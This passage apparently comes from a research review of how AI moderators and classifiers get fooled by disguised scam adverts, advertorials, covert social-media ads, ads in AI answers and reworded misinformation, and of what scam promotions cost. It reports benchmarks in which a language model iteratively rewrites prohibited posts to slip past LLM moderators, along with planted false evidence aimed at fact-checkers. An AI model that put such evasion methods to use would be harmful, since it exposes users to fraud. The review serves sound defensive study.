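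Much of the difficulty came from overlap between the rules, because sellers of weight-loss products often claim health benefits and sellers of health products often promise weight control. When the team merged the overlapping rules into a single list of 26 labels, GPT-4.1's full accuracy on the same texts rose from 31.59% to about 54%, even though the instructions were now around 7,000 tokens long. That is close to the experts' 57%, but the experts used the original rules and would probably also have done better with the merged ones.

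A review of 100 of GPT-4o's errors on images supports this explanation. In 79 of them, the model identified the relevant content but could not find the rule that applied (46 cases) or misunderstood it (33). Missing or distorted information, the usual effect of a disguise, accounted for only 17. On the texts, letting the largest Qwen3 model reason at length before answering barely changed its full accuracy, which went from 27.46% to 27.50%. EVADE-Bench therefore tests how well models apply rules at least as much as how well they recognise disguises.

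### Posts rewritten after every rejection

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when a seller revises a rejected text and tries again, which a fixed collection of listings can't show. Their study, *EvoHarmBench*, started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts were split about evenly among five categories, including gambling and fraud, and "advertising and traffic diversion", which mostly means luring users off the platform. The team then sorted the posts into 229 groups with similar messages and disguises.

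In each round, a language model called DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rewrites every post in a group according to one shared strategy. The model under test, acting as moderator, passes or blocks each rewrite and gives its reasons. DeepSeek then compares each rewrite with the original and rates from 1 to 5 how well the prohibited message survives. Finally, it uses the verdicts, reasons and ratings to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it raises the group's average score. A rewrite's score is

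score = b × (rating − 1) / 4,

where b is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if it blocks it.

The attack success rate here is the share of all rewrites that pass the moderator and are rated at least 3. The rating requirement excludes rewrites that pass only because they have lost their message. For example, if 16 of a group's 20 rewrites pass and 13 of those 16 are rated at least 3, the rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

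| Moderator | Original posts missed | Success after rewriting, all posts | Gambling and fraud | Advertising and traffic diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 97.7% | 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 97.6% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 95.1% | 82.7% |
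| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 89.8% | 82.2% |

The models missed 38.4% of the posts before the program rewrote anything, so rewriting raised the miss rate by about 42 percentage points. The starting rate is high partly because every post had already got past a moderation system, and perhaps also because the models had instructions to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. With stricter instructions, the models might have caught more, but the benchmark contains no acceptable posts, so it can't measure how many false positives would result.

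Models could recognise one disguised version of a post and still miss the next. All seven models caught every post promoting gambling platforms in its original wording, but after twelve rounds of rewriting, the rewrites evaded detection 85.7% of the time on average. Across the benchmark, most of the increase in evasion came in the early rounds.

Smaller models did worse. Disguises succeeded against six versions of three small open models at an average rate of 91.2%, and 99.7% for gambling and fraud. This matters because a successful disguise makes a case look easy, and many platforms leave easy cases to small models.

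Results depend heavily on how the test works. In *Yuvion LLM* (2026), an overlapping team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested GPT-5.4 on posts in more standard wording. For gambling and fraud, the model had an F1 score of 90.5 out of 100, a measure that penalises both false negatives and false positives. The team then had a program rewrite posts, and multiplied the share that got past the model by a score for how much of the meaning survived. The rewritten posts scored 38.5% against GPT-5.4 for gambling and fraud but 7.0% for advertising, compared with the 82.0% success rate against GPT-5.5 in EvoHarmBench.

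The difference in measures can't fully explain the gap in advertising. If 82% of the adverts had got past GPT-5.4, a result of 7.0% would mean that less than a tenth of their meaning survived on average. The attack was probably also weaker. Gambling and fraud was the hardest category for all six models in that test and the second hardest for the leading models in EvoHarmBench, so the claim that this category is especially vulnerable is better supported than any particular percentage.

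### Could people still read the rewrites?

To check DeepSeek's ratings, two people judged whether rewrites still conveyed the original harmful message, and a supervisor made the final decision. The results cover 438 rewrites that had passed moderation:

| DeepSeek's rating | Rewrites | Message survived, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher | 272 | 228 (84%) |
| Below 3 | 166 | 128 (77%) |

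The rating barely separates readable rewrites from unreadable ones. People found the message intact in 81% of all rewrites, so calling every rewrite readable would have been right almost as often as a high rating was. The team also reports sampling 260 highly rated rewrites, but its results include 272.

Jian and colleagues describe their average success rate of 80.3% as a conservative lower bound, since people could understand many rewrites that were rated too low to count. But the true rate could be lower. If 16% of the counted successes had lost their message, the average would fall to about 67%. Adding the readable rewrites with low ratings would raise it again, but it would reach 80.3% only if the moderators had blocked fewer than about 3% of all rewrites. Assuming that the sample is representative of the seven leading models, the true average is between 67% and 82%, which is still high.

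Buyers might understand less than these judges did, because they see only the rewrite. DeepSeek was given the original post when it rated each rewrite, and the human judges presumably were too, since they had to decide whether its message had survived. For posts that contain contact details, a rating of 3 means recovering them takes substantial reasoning. Someone looking for an illegal betting site might make that effort, but someone scrolling past an advert for a savings product probably won't.

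### How realistic is the attacker?

The simulated attacker gets much more feedback than real advertisers usually do. An average group has about 22 posts, so twelve rounds produce more than 260 verdicts, each with the moderator's reasons. Advertisers usually learn only that a platform has rejected their advert and which policy it broke. Meta's review can take up to a day, so twelve rounds could take twelve days, and the advertiser may lose its account after repeated violations. An advertiser with many accounts can speed this up by testing several versions at once.

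One of the team's additional experiments comes closer to simulating an attacker who gets no feedback from the target. The team submitted 1,000 final rewrites developed against one model once to another. The rewrites succeeded between 48.7% and 55.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% against the model they were developed for. The three models in this experiment had missed 31.7% to 37.1% of the original posts, so developing the rewrites against a different model still added roughly 14 to 21 points. For a seller who can't query the platform freely, about 50% is a better guide than 80.3%, although both figures come from posts that had already escaped moderation once.

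The attack also depends on a rewriting model that is capable and does not refuse the task. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek as the rewriter but only 39.9% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Gemini had already missed 37.1% of the original posts, so twelve rounds of rewriting by Qwen3-32B added little. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the rate was 12.3%, mainly because that model refused, warned about the risks or produced harmless text in about 79% of cases. But anyone can use DeepSeek, so one model's refusals offer limited protection.

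The simulated defence is also unrealistically simple. Each moderator is a general-purpose model with short instructions, and it receives only the text, whereas a real platform can also use account data, images, linked pages and human reviewers. However, the original posts are evidence that real sellers do get past working systems, though not of how often they fail first.

Sellers may also target the AI reviewer. In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a live attempt to influence an AI advert reviewer, but said it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed one.

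### What about financial promotions?

No public test appears to measure how well classifiers recognise disguised financial promotions. *Scam Shield* (2025), which proposes a detector for scam messages, also notes a lack of benchmarks for scams altered to evade detection.

The closest laboratory evidence concerns undisguised messages. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. Annotators had labelled each message as a scam, clean or uncertain. With simple instructions, the best model, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 period, recognised 58 of the 64 investment scams (91%).

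It achieved this by readily labelling messages as scams. It correctly labelled only 58% of the clean messages, and its published scores imply that it labelled about 43% of the clean and uncertain messages combined as scams. An advertising platform could not block honest customers at close to that rate, so it would need to accept more missed scams.

In the same study, a BERT model trained on some of the messages classified 59% of similar ones correctly, but only 39% of about 60,000 real messages held by a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, classified about 60% correctly in both sets. Nobody had rewritten the company's messages to fool BERT, so a classifier's accuracy can fall sharply on unfamiliar messages even without an attack.

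Regulators use their own detection tools, but the available figures measure activity, not how many scams the tools missed or how many honest promotions they flagged. Finance Magnates' *The 66% Problem* reports that India's securities regulator has used an in-house AI tool to remove more than 120,000 social media posts. ASIC, the Australian regulator, uses a contractor that searches for investment scam websites and the social media adverts that lead to them. According to Bahr's *FCA updates data strategy to tackle online scams*, Britain's FCA scans about 100,000 new websites a day.

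The FCA's results for authorised firms do not give a detection rate either. The FCA says new technology helped it find firms that fell short of its standards. Firms amended or withdrew almost 20,000 promotions in 2024 after it intervened, up from fewer than 600 in 2021, but the rise could reflect better detection, more effort or more bad promotions. The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* lists 3,697 promotions amended or withdrawn but only 1,358 reviewed, presumably because one review can lead a firm to change several promotions. Dividing one number by the other would not give the detection rate.

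Some firms also check promotions before publishing them. Panayi's *Rosemount financial promotions tool built to get ahead of 'AI-generated nonsense'* describes an AI tool that a British network of financial advisers uses to check its members' drafts against the FCA's rules. Advisers who submit their drafts want to comply, so even high accuracy on those drafts would be weak evidence that such a tool could catch people trying to evade it.

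The gambling and fraud results are therefore the nearest substitute. The category includes false promises of high returns, but it also covers betting tips, fake officials and requests for verification codes, and Jian and colleagues give no separate figure for investment offers. The posts also all come from Chinese platforms. The 89.8% is therefore not an estimate for investment adverts, but it does suggest that a model's ability to recognise a familiar investment scam is a poor guide to whether it will recognise a reworded one.

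Investment fraudsters may need a different kind of disguise from gambling promoters. Gambling promoters can use coded messages because their readers often know what they are looking for. An investment advert has to look trustworthy, so the fraudster does better to sound like a lawful firm. *Yuvion LLM* suggests that rewrites about gambling and fraud succeed by exploiting ambiguous meanings, which are common in investment advertising. An honest fund and a fraudulent one can both write about experience, growth and opportunity. In that case, the text may contain nothing for even an excellent classifier to detect, and the platform has to look at who is advertising.

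Many illegal financial adverts on live platforms come from advertisers the regulator has already identified. Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026) reports that an FCA review found 1,052 adverts for currency trading and certain complex financial products on Meta's platforms in one week of November 2025, all from unauthorised advertisers. The FCA had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of them to Meta. In a separate operation in April 2026, the regulator found 1,267 illegal financial adverts in social media accounts that it asked platforms to take down. FX News Group's *FCA makes 120 account takedown requests to social media platforms* reports that 66% came from firms or individuals already on the FCA's public Warning List. These counts do not show whether anyone had disguised the wording, but a platform that could match advertisers to the FCA's records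 could have identified most of the adverts without interpreting their text.

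## What happens when advertising or false reports are sorted as ordinary news?

Readers judge a claim partly by who is making it, so they trust an advert or a false report more than they should when it passes as ordinary news. Disguised advertising is common. In a study that ended in February 2025, 193 of 450 news websites carried adverts that led to sales pages made to look like news articles. The danger from false and biased reports is harder to assess. Changing a few words often gets them past a classifier in laboratory tests, but this is weak evidence of the danger because many of the changes also alter what the text says.

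### Sales pages that look like news

In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) followed adverts on news websites to the pages they linked to. They took the websites from traffic rankings for 59 countries and visited them five times from each of three locations, two in the European Union and one in the United States, collecting about 186,000 different advert links. Typically, a reader clicks on a link among the day's stories and arrives at an outside page that reads like an article, often with testimonials or comments, but promotes a product. The study did not cover sponsored articles that news outlets publish themselves.

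A program searched for pages with features typical of advertorials, such as a particular block of testimonials or one of 103 legal phrases in seven languages. It flagged a page only if a classifier trained on data from security and reputation services also rated the page's web domain as suspicious. When people checked 731 pages by hand, every page the program had flagged was an advertorial, but it had flagged only 60% of the advertorials.

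The count of 193 websites is therefore a minimum. From any single location, 35% to 37% of the websites served at least one such advert, and these sites included CNN, The Guardian and Euronews. The share of adverts that lead to advertorials is less certain. The program flagged a little over 10,000 of the 186,000 links, or 5% to 6%, and correcting for the pages it missed would raise this to about 9%. But when people labelled two random samples of 1,000 adverts, they found 157 advertorials in one and at least 229 in the other, so the true share is probably well above the program's figure.

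American visitors encountered 223 advertorial domains, while visitors at each European location encountered about 90. News websites based in Europe were also less likely to carry the adverts (23%) than those based in Asia (43%) or North America (42%). Stricter regulation might explain the lower European figures, but the team did not test this.

Health products and services made up 44.5% of the advertorials, compared with 6% of ordinary adverts. Together with shopping and home products, they made up about 85% of the advertorials. Any investment offers fall within the remaining 15% or so, which makes the study much better evidence about health claims than about financial ones.

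Many of the pages disclose that they are advertising, but in places where few readers will look. Short labels such as "Advertorial" usually sit at the top. The fuller disclaimer, which explains that the page is an advertisement or that its owner earns money from the product, typically appears 96% of the way down. About 42% of disclaimers had less contrast with the background than web accessibility guidelines require, and 69% of the labels and disclaimers used smaller type than the page's median. The disclaimers read at an American eighth- or ninth-grade level, compared with fifth or sixth grade for the sales text. The team also points to the disclaimers' more varied vocabulary, but this is weak evidence that they are harder to read, because short texts naturally repeat fewer words.

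These figures don't reveal how many advertorials have no disclaimer at all, because the program used disclaimers as one way of finding them.

It is also unclear whether anyone fooled a classifier. Taboola served about 64% of the adverts and Outbrain about 31%. Both companies place "recommended" links on news websites. Papadogiannakis and colleagues write that advertorials get past the filters of even the largest advertising networks, but the networks may simply have accepted some of the adverts. Some operators hid their advertorials by showing an unrelated business or an error message on the home page and keeping the advertorials at other addresses on the same domain. This could mislead a reviewer without any change to the wording.

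A classifier that read only the text would be at a disadvantage because the advertorials were closer in length to news articles than to other adverts. Their code was more distinctive, as the median advertorial had less than a quarter as much code as the median news article and contacted 8 outside services, compared with 19 for the news article.

### Paid posts that look personal

On social media, a paid recommendation can look like an ordinary user's. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CHASM*, collected 4,992 posts without an advertising label from the Chinese platform RedNote (Xiaohongshu). Annotators identified 612 as covert adverts, defined as posts that promote a product for payment from the brand but are presented as ordinary content. Another 1,127 posts discussed products without any intention to advertise, and these are the hardest to distinguish from covert adverts.

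The team gave 15 models a short description of what to look for, along with each post's text, images and comments. Three of the results were:

| Model | Share of covert adverts found | Share of flagged posts that were covert adverts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8% | 47.3% |

Among models not trained on the collection, GPT-4o had the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 score of 59.7 out of 100. Training on the collection raised the small Qwen model's score from 42.1 to 75.6. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

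The labels are partly guesswork because the definition depends on payment, which the annotators had to infer from clues in the posts, such as purchase links, exaggerated praise or a focus on one brand. Their initial agreement was moderate (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Having three people vote on the difficult posts raised accuracy on test questions from 78% to 94%, but the researchers had settled the answers to those questions by discussion. A model that disagrees with a label may sometimes be right, and an advertiser who knows the clues can avoid them.

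### Adverts inside AI answers

An advert in a chatbot's answer may have no page layout to separate it from the rest. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors trained on one style of advert can recognise others. They trained seven detectors on a public collection of about 45,000 answers from AI search tools. Language models had inserted adverts into 14,000 of these answers.

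The team then replaced the adverts in the 1,904 test answers that contained them. The new adverts combined open or subtle promotion with an emotional or factual appeal, while the product and the surrounding answer stayed the same. Subtle, factual adverts written by newer language models were the hardest for most detectors:

| Detector | Original adverts found | Subtle, factual adverts found |
|---|---|---|
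| ModernBERT, labelling each word piece | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word piece | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, comparing sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, comparing sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, comparing sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The last two are simple programs that could easily run on a phone or laptop, where an advert blocker has to work. A change of style worsened their performance far more than that of the best detector, which marks the exact words that belong to the advert.

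The best result may overstate how well detectors would work in practice. The adverts are artificial, and the team did not revise them after seeing which ones a detector caught, though a determined advertiser would. A detector may also pick up the join where one model has added a sentence to another's answer, and there might be no join if a single model wrote the answer and the advert together.

### False and biased reports

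A credibility classifier estimates whether a text is reliable, often from its wording alone. BODEGA, a set of tests that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built from existing collections, measures how easily an attacker can mislead one. It has four tasks:

| Task | What the classifier reads | What it should flag |
|---|---|---|
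| Hyperpartisan news | A whole article | Articles from strongly partisan outlets |
| Propaganda | One sentence | Sentences that use a propaganda technique |
| Fact checking | A claim with evidence from Wikipedia | Claims that the evidence refutes |
| Rumours | A Twitter post and its replies | Threads that start with a rumour |

Only the fact-checking task is directly about truth. A partisan outlet can publish an accurate story, and some rumours turn out to be true.

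Instead of setting a minimum similarity, BODEGA combines success and similarity in one number:

score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters.

BODEGA scores each altered text by multiplying its similarity to the original in meaning and in characters, and the score is 0 if the classifier's label doesn't change. A separate language model rates the similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. The similarity of characters is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. For example, if an attacker changes 10 characters in a 200-character post, the similarity of characters is 0.95. If the similarity of meaning is 0.80 and the label changes, the score is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. BODEGA then averages the scores over all the texts.

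The best attack on hyperpartisan news changed 90% of the labels and scored 0.56 overall, with averages of 0.63 for meaning and 0.97 for characters. It needed an average of 910 queries per article and received a numerical score for each, which is far more feedback than a platform usually gives. Attacks on single sentences needed far fewer queries, often under 100.

One successful edit shows how hard it is to judge meaning. The original sentence began "Despite the hysteria of the left" and went on to say that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. The attack replaced "Despite" with "Given", and the classifier no longer labeled the sentence as propaganda. It is still propaganda because it keeps the loaded word "hysteria", but its logic has changed.

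Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller, older ones. The table shows the best attack's score when the aim was to get unreliable texts accepted, so a lower number means a more robust classifier:

| Task | Small network | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
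| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The larger of the two Gemma models, both from 2024, was more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks. On fact checking, its score was 27% higher, where a higher score means greater vulnerability. But it did much better than BERT on whole news articles, and its average over the four tasks (0.45) was slightly lower than BERT's (0.47). The smallest network was the most vulnerable on every task. These results suggest that size alone does not guarantee robustness, but they don't show that larger models are generally weaker.

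In 2024 the CheckThat! contest invited teams to attack classifiers on BODEGA's four tasks and a fifth about COVID-19. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry that combined several existing methods. The entry scored 0.91 against BERT on hyperpartisan news, where the best earlier attack had scored 0.60. On fact checking, it changed 98% to 100% of the labels.

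People then judged that only 11% of the entry's altered texts had kept their meaning, although the automatic scores for meaning ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. In a sample of individual edits that the team examined, about half introduced false information, such as changing a professional athlete into a professional maid. Another quarter reversed the statement. For example, a claim that the film *Grease* "did not have a soundtrack" was changed to say that it did. The new claim is true, so a fact-checking classifier that changes its label from false to true is correct.

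Przybyła and colleagues had earlier checked altered texts by hand and found a much better result, with 82.5% keeping their meaning. But they checked only the 20 highest-scoring examples from each task, all from attacks on the weakest classifier. The judges of the contest entry also assessed each text as a whole, and one bad edit can spoil a text of six sentences. The 11% figure is probably closer to what an attacker could expect from these methods without checking the results.

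Newer attacks do more than swap words. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to June 2026. In some of the studies, a language model rewrites a false story in a different tone or with different signs of credibility while keeping its claim. In others, the attacker leaves the story unchanged and adds misleading comments beneath it, or plants documents where an automated fact-checker will look for evidence. An attack called Fact2Fiction predicts how the fact-checker will split a claim into parts and plants false evidence to match.

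A fact-checker that looks up evidence should depend less on a story's wording, but attackers can then target the evidence. It is uncertain how often the newer attacks would work in practice. The survey sorts them by type but does not rank their success rates, and Wei and colleagues warn that many experiments give the attacker inside knowledge, plenty of queries or repeated feedback.

### What readers lose

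Most people seem not to notice when they are reading an advert. Papadogiannakis and colleagues cite a study by Amazeen and Wojdynski (2020) in which only 9% of about 800 adults recognised adverts designed to blend in with a publisher's own content. Those who did recognise them trusted the publisher less. Publishers therefore have a reason to make labels faint, because a label clear enough to help readers can hurt the publisher. Heineking and colleagues also note that these adverts work better when readers don't realise they are adverts, and that some publishers use small print or low contrast for their disclosures.

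The 9% comes from one experiment and would vary with the label's design. It also measures only recognition. Someone who mistakes an advert for an article will not necessarily believe it or buy anything.

Misplaced trust matters most when readers can't easily check a claim. About 30% of the advertorial domains that the American visitor encountered carried a notice that the product was not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Someone who takes the page for health reporting and never reaches the notice might buy a useless supplement or put off treatment. Some pages had invented authors, and seven weight-loss sites had identical comments from the same supposed customers, so even a careful reader looking for independent opinions would find false ones. Similarly, readers who take a paid article about an investment for journalism can mistake the seller's promises for independent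 reporting.

Recommendation systems can then spread the material further. Adverts for a single advertorial domain appeared on 116 news websites to a visitor at one European location, and seeing the same claim on several trusted sites may make it more believable. For false reports, Wei and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) on "truth decay", in which fake news written by language models affects how a news recommendation system ranks stories, and so how visible reliable ones are. The survey identified no defence aimed directly at this. The effect could plausibly occur in any system that learns from what it has already shown people, but an experiment on a recommendation model doesn't measure how many real readers have seen a false story because of it.

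Warning labels on news are not a simple remedy either. A 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that fact-checks written by a language model can, in some conditions, make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Honest writing flagged by mistake

The classifiers also mistake honest posts for adverts. At the rates measured for GPT-4o, the model would catch about 510 covert adverts in the whole RedNote collection and wrongly flag about 590 honest posts. If nearly all of those mistakes fell on the 1,127 honest posts about products, as seems likely, the model would flag about half of those posts.

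Among the detectors of adverts in AI answers, the support-vector machine flagged roughly 40% of the answers that contained no advert, while the best detector flagged about 0.2%. For hyperpartisan news, BERT's F1 score was only 75 out of 100 before anyone altered an article, so it missed many hyperpartisan articles, wrongly flagged many others, or both.

A news outlet could lose readers if a platform hides a wrongly flagged story, and income if advertisers avoid it. These tests do not measure either loss, because the researchers ran the classifiers on stored texts and no platform acted on the results.

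Researchers have caused such errors deliberately in the laboratory. Some of BODEGA's tests count a change of label in either direction. The best fact-checking attack against BERT scored 0.53 over all the texts, but no attack scored above 0.41 on the false claims that BERT had detected. The best attack must therefore have scored at least about 0.6 on the remaining texts. Nearly all of these were true claims, which BERT labelled false when the attack succeeded. This probably overstates the danger, since changing a name or number in a true claim can easily make it false, and then the flag is correct. The pattern was reversed for rumours, where the attack that worked best on them can have scored at most about 0.15 on the other threads, which were mostly reliable.

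A rival or a hostile government can reply to a newspaper's story, even though it usually can't edit it. BODEGA's rumour task treats replies as part of the text, and Wei and colleagues list several studies in which added comments misled a detector, including one that reused real comments from other users. They also cite an attack on software that monitors cybersecurity threats, in which altered texts set off false alarms. These experiments show that an outsider could plausibly get an honest story flagged by a system that uses comments as input, but they do not document anyone doing so to a news outlet.

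## How large are the losses from scam promotions, and how much do fooled classifiers contribute?

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, including $1.1 billion to investment scams. No published evidence shows how much of this they lost because altered wording fooled a classifier. The best-documented failures to stop scam adverts, mostly at Meta, had causes unrelated to the adverts' wording.

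### What people report losing

Both totals come from the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), an analysis of complaints from the public. The annual losses were:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $261m | $789m | $1.2bn | $1.5bn | $1.9bn | $2.1bn |

Growth slowed to about 11% in 2025, but the FTC collected no reports during that year's government shutdown, so the latest total is probably somewhat low.

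Shopping scams are more common than investment scams but cost far less. More than 40% of people who lost money to social media scams said it started with an order from an advert. ABC7 San Francisco's *Americans lost $95M via social media ads* (2026) gives an FTC figure of $95 million for purchases through scam adverts, though it may not cover the same period as the $2.1 billion. Romance scams caused the second-largest losses, $298 million, after investment scams.

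The FTC says the real losses are likely to be much higher than the $2.1 billion reported, but does not estimate them. It cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing $2.1 billion by 0.048 gives about $44 billion, which is probably too high, because the 4.8% is a share of people, not of money, and someone who loses their retirement savings is presumably more likely to complain than someone who loses $40 on a pair of shoes. If the complaints cover half of the money lost, the true total is $4.2 billion, and if they cover a tenth, it is $21 billion.

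However, the $2.1 billion is also too broad a figure for judging advert moderation, because many of these scams involve no advert for a classifier to stop. In one case described in the Reuters articles collected by the Pulitzer Prizes, a former Canadian army officer lost C$40,000 to a cryptocurrency scam after a fraudster took over a friend's Facebook account. An internal Meta presentation from December 2024 estimated that every day the company's users encountered 22 billion scam attempts that didn't involve paid adverts, compared with 15 billion showings of scam adverts.

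European figures also cover more than scam adverts. *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), from BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, puts consumers' losses to all kinds of fraud at up to €4.2 billion in 2024. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of losses to payment scams in 2023, but that share includes scams that used messages and marketplace listings as well as adverts.

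### What Meta earns from the adverts

Meta's internal estimates cover only adverts, but they measure the company's revenue rather than victims' losses. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. In another document, Meta estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud.

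Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters the true figure was lower because the estimate included many legitimate adverts. He declined to give an updated number. He also said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months.

The $7 billion figure gives a rough idea of the losses, because fraudsters would not keep spending that much unless they took more from victims. If most of the adverts in that category are scams, worldwide losses from adverts on Meta's platforms alone probably exceed $7 billion a year. This is compatible with the much smaller FTC total, which covers only losses that Americans reported. But Stone's objection to the broader estimate may also apply to the $7 billion figure.

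### From an advert to a lost pension

In a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in New York, six investors say they lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a small company then listed on NASDAQ. They include Atul Shah, who runs a small dry-cleaning business in Georgia, and his wife Amita, a retired pharmacist. The account below is the investors' allegation, and much of it also appears in a criminal case.

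The scheme began with adverts on Facebook and Instagram for investment clubs supposedly linked to celebrities, well-known investors or advisory firms. People who clicked on an advert joined a WhatsApp group, where fraudsters posed as financial advisers. An FBI agent described the same route from Facebook to WhatsApp in ABC7 Chicago's *7 indicted in massive 'ramp-and-dump' investment fraud scheme*.

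In January 2025 the supposed advisers began recommending China Liberal's shares. They circulated a fake analyst report and promised that a merger with an American education company would bring "explosive growth". According to the complaint, the company had issued an additional 240 million shares to the fraudsters' associates and its managers concealed this for most of the month, so investors believed that only about 29 million shares existed. The advisers told victims to buy at particular prices while the associates placed matching orders to sell.

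The Shahs first bought shares on 23 January. On 30 January investors learned about the extra shares and the price collapsed. The couple lost about $1.8 million, including everything they had saved for retirement over 30 years. Professional experience did not protect another investor, who had worked at a private investment firm and lost more than $1.4 million.

In March 2025, U.S. prosecutors announced charges against seven people from Malaysia and Taiwan (U.S. Department of Justice, *Federal Law Enforcement in Chicago Seizes $214 Million*). None was in custody, and all are presumed innocent. The investors estimate their total losses at more than $300 million. In February 2026, the Department of Justice opened a compensation fund with more than $200 million in forfeited money, so victims may recover about two-thirds of what they lost. Few victims of online fraud recover that much, because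 the money has usually left the country.

This one scheme's losses equal more than a quarter of the $1.1 billion that Americans reported losing to social media investment scams in 2025. That is large enough to distort the annual statistics, although it is unclear how many of the scheme's victims complained to the FTC.

The case also shows that adverts may contain only a small part of a fraud. The adverts invited people to join a club, and the false claims about the company came later, in private groups. A classifier might have caught the use of a celebrity's name, but it could not have checked a share recommendation that was not in the adverts. Meta said it cooperated with the investigation and removed thousands of accounts. None of these reports on the case gives the scores that Meta's systems assigned to the adverts, so there is no basis for saying that the adverts' wording fooled a classifier.

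### Why a scam advert runs

Four different failures can put the same advert on the screen, and each would leave its own trace in a platform's records:

| Reason | What happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered wording | The classifier gave the text a lower score than it would give the same claim in plain words | Scores for both versions |
| Disguised page or account | The platform reviewed a harmless page or trusted a false identity | Copies of the pages that reviewers and users saw, and the account's real owner |
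| High threshold | The system suspected fraud, but the score was too low to trigger action | The score and the threshold on that day |
| Ignored report | The advert stayed up after someone reported it | The report and the platform's decision |

There is little evidence about altered wording on live platforms. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business, found that technology firms in China sell tools for disguising fraudulent adverts as innocent ones. From Reuters' description of the finding, these tools might change the text, the pictures or the linked page. Laboratory tests show that rewording can get prohibited posts past leading models, but they don't measure how often fraudsters rely on it.

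Disguised accounts are better documented. An ordinary account requires little more than a name and a date of birth, and Propellerfish found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread. Some advertisers use AI to produce false documents in case Meta checks. Others rent accounts from established advertising agencies. More than half of the adverts from Beijing Tengze Technology, which was on Meta's internal list of its 200 largest advertisers, broke the rules against deceptive practices. A Reuters reporter looked for the company's listed address on a residential street in a mountain town and found that it did not exist. Meta said it had since cut ties with the company.

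The clearest evidence concerns Meta's 95% threshold for banning an advertiser. The score describes the advertiser's overall behaviour, so the wording of one advert may have had little effect on it. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts that carried higher legal risk, so stopping about 4% of that income would have used up the whole allowance. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

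Some adverts run even after the system has flagged them. Meta gives large Chinese agencies a protection called "mistake prevention", under which flagged adverts stay up until a person reviews them, which can take days or never happen. In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had placed $28 million of prohibited adverts in one month, and protected accounts were responsible for more than three-quarters of the spending. Meta says those numbers were not final. Much of the money therefore came through accounts where a correct flag would not have stopped an advert immediately, though the numbers don't show how many of the adverts Meta's classifier had flagged.

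A Reuters reporter tested these accounts in November 2025 with adverts offering a 10% return every week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. The reporter did not try to disguise the offer, yet the adverts ran for a week, reached more than 20,000 people and drew dozens of enquiries. This was only one test, and Reuters could not see whether the classifier missed the adverts or flagged them without effect.

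### What happens to reported adverts

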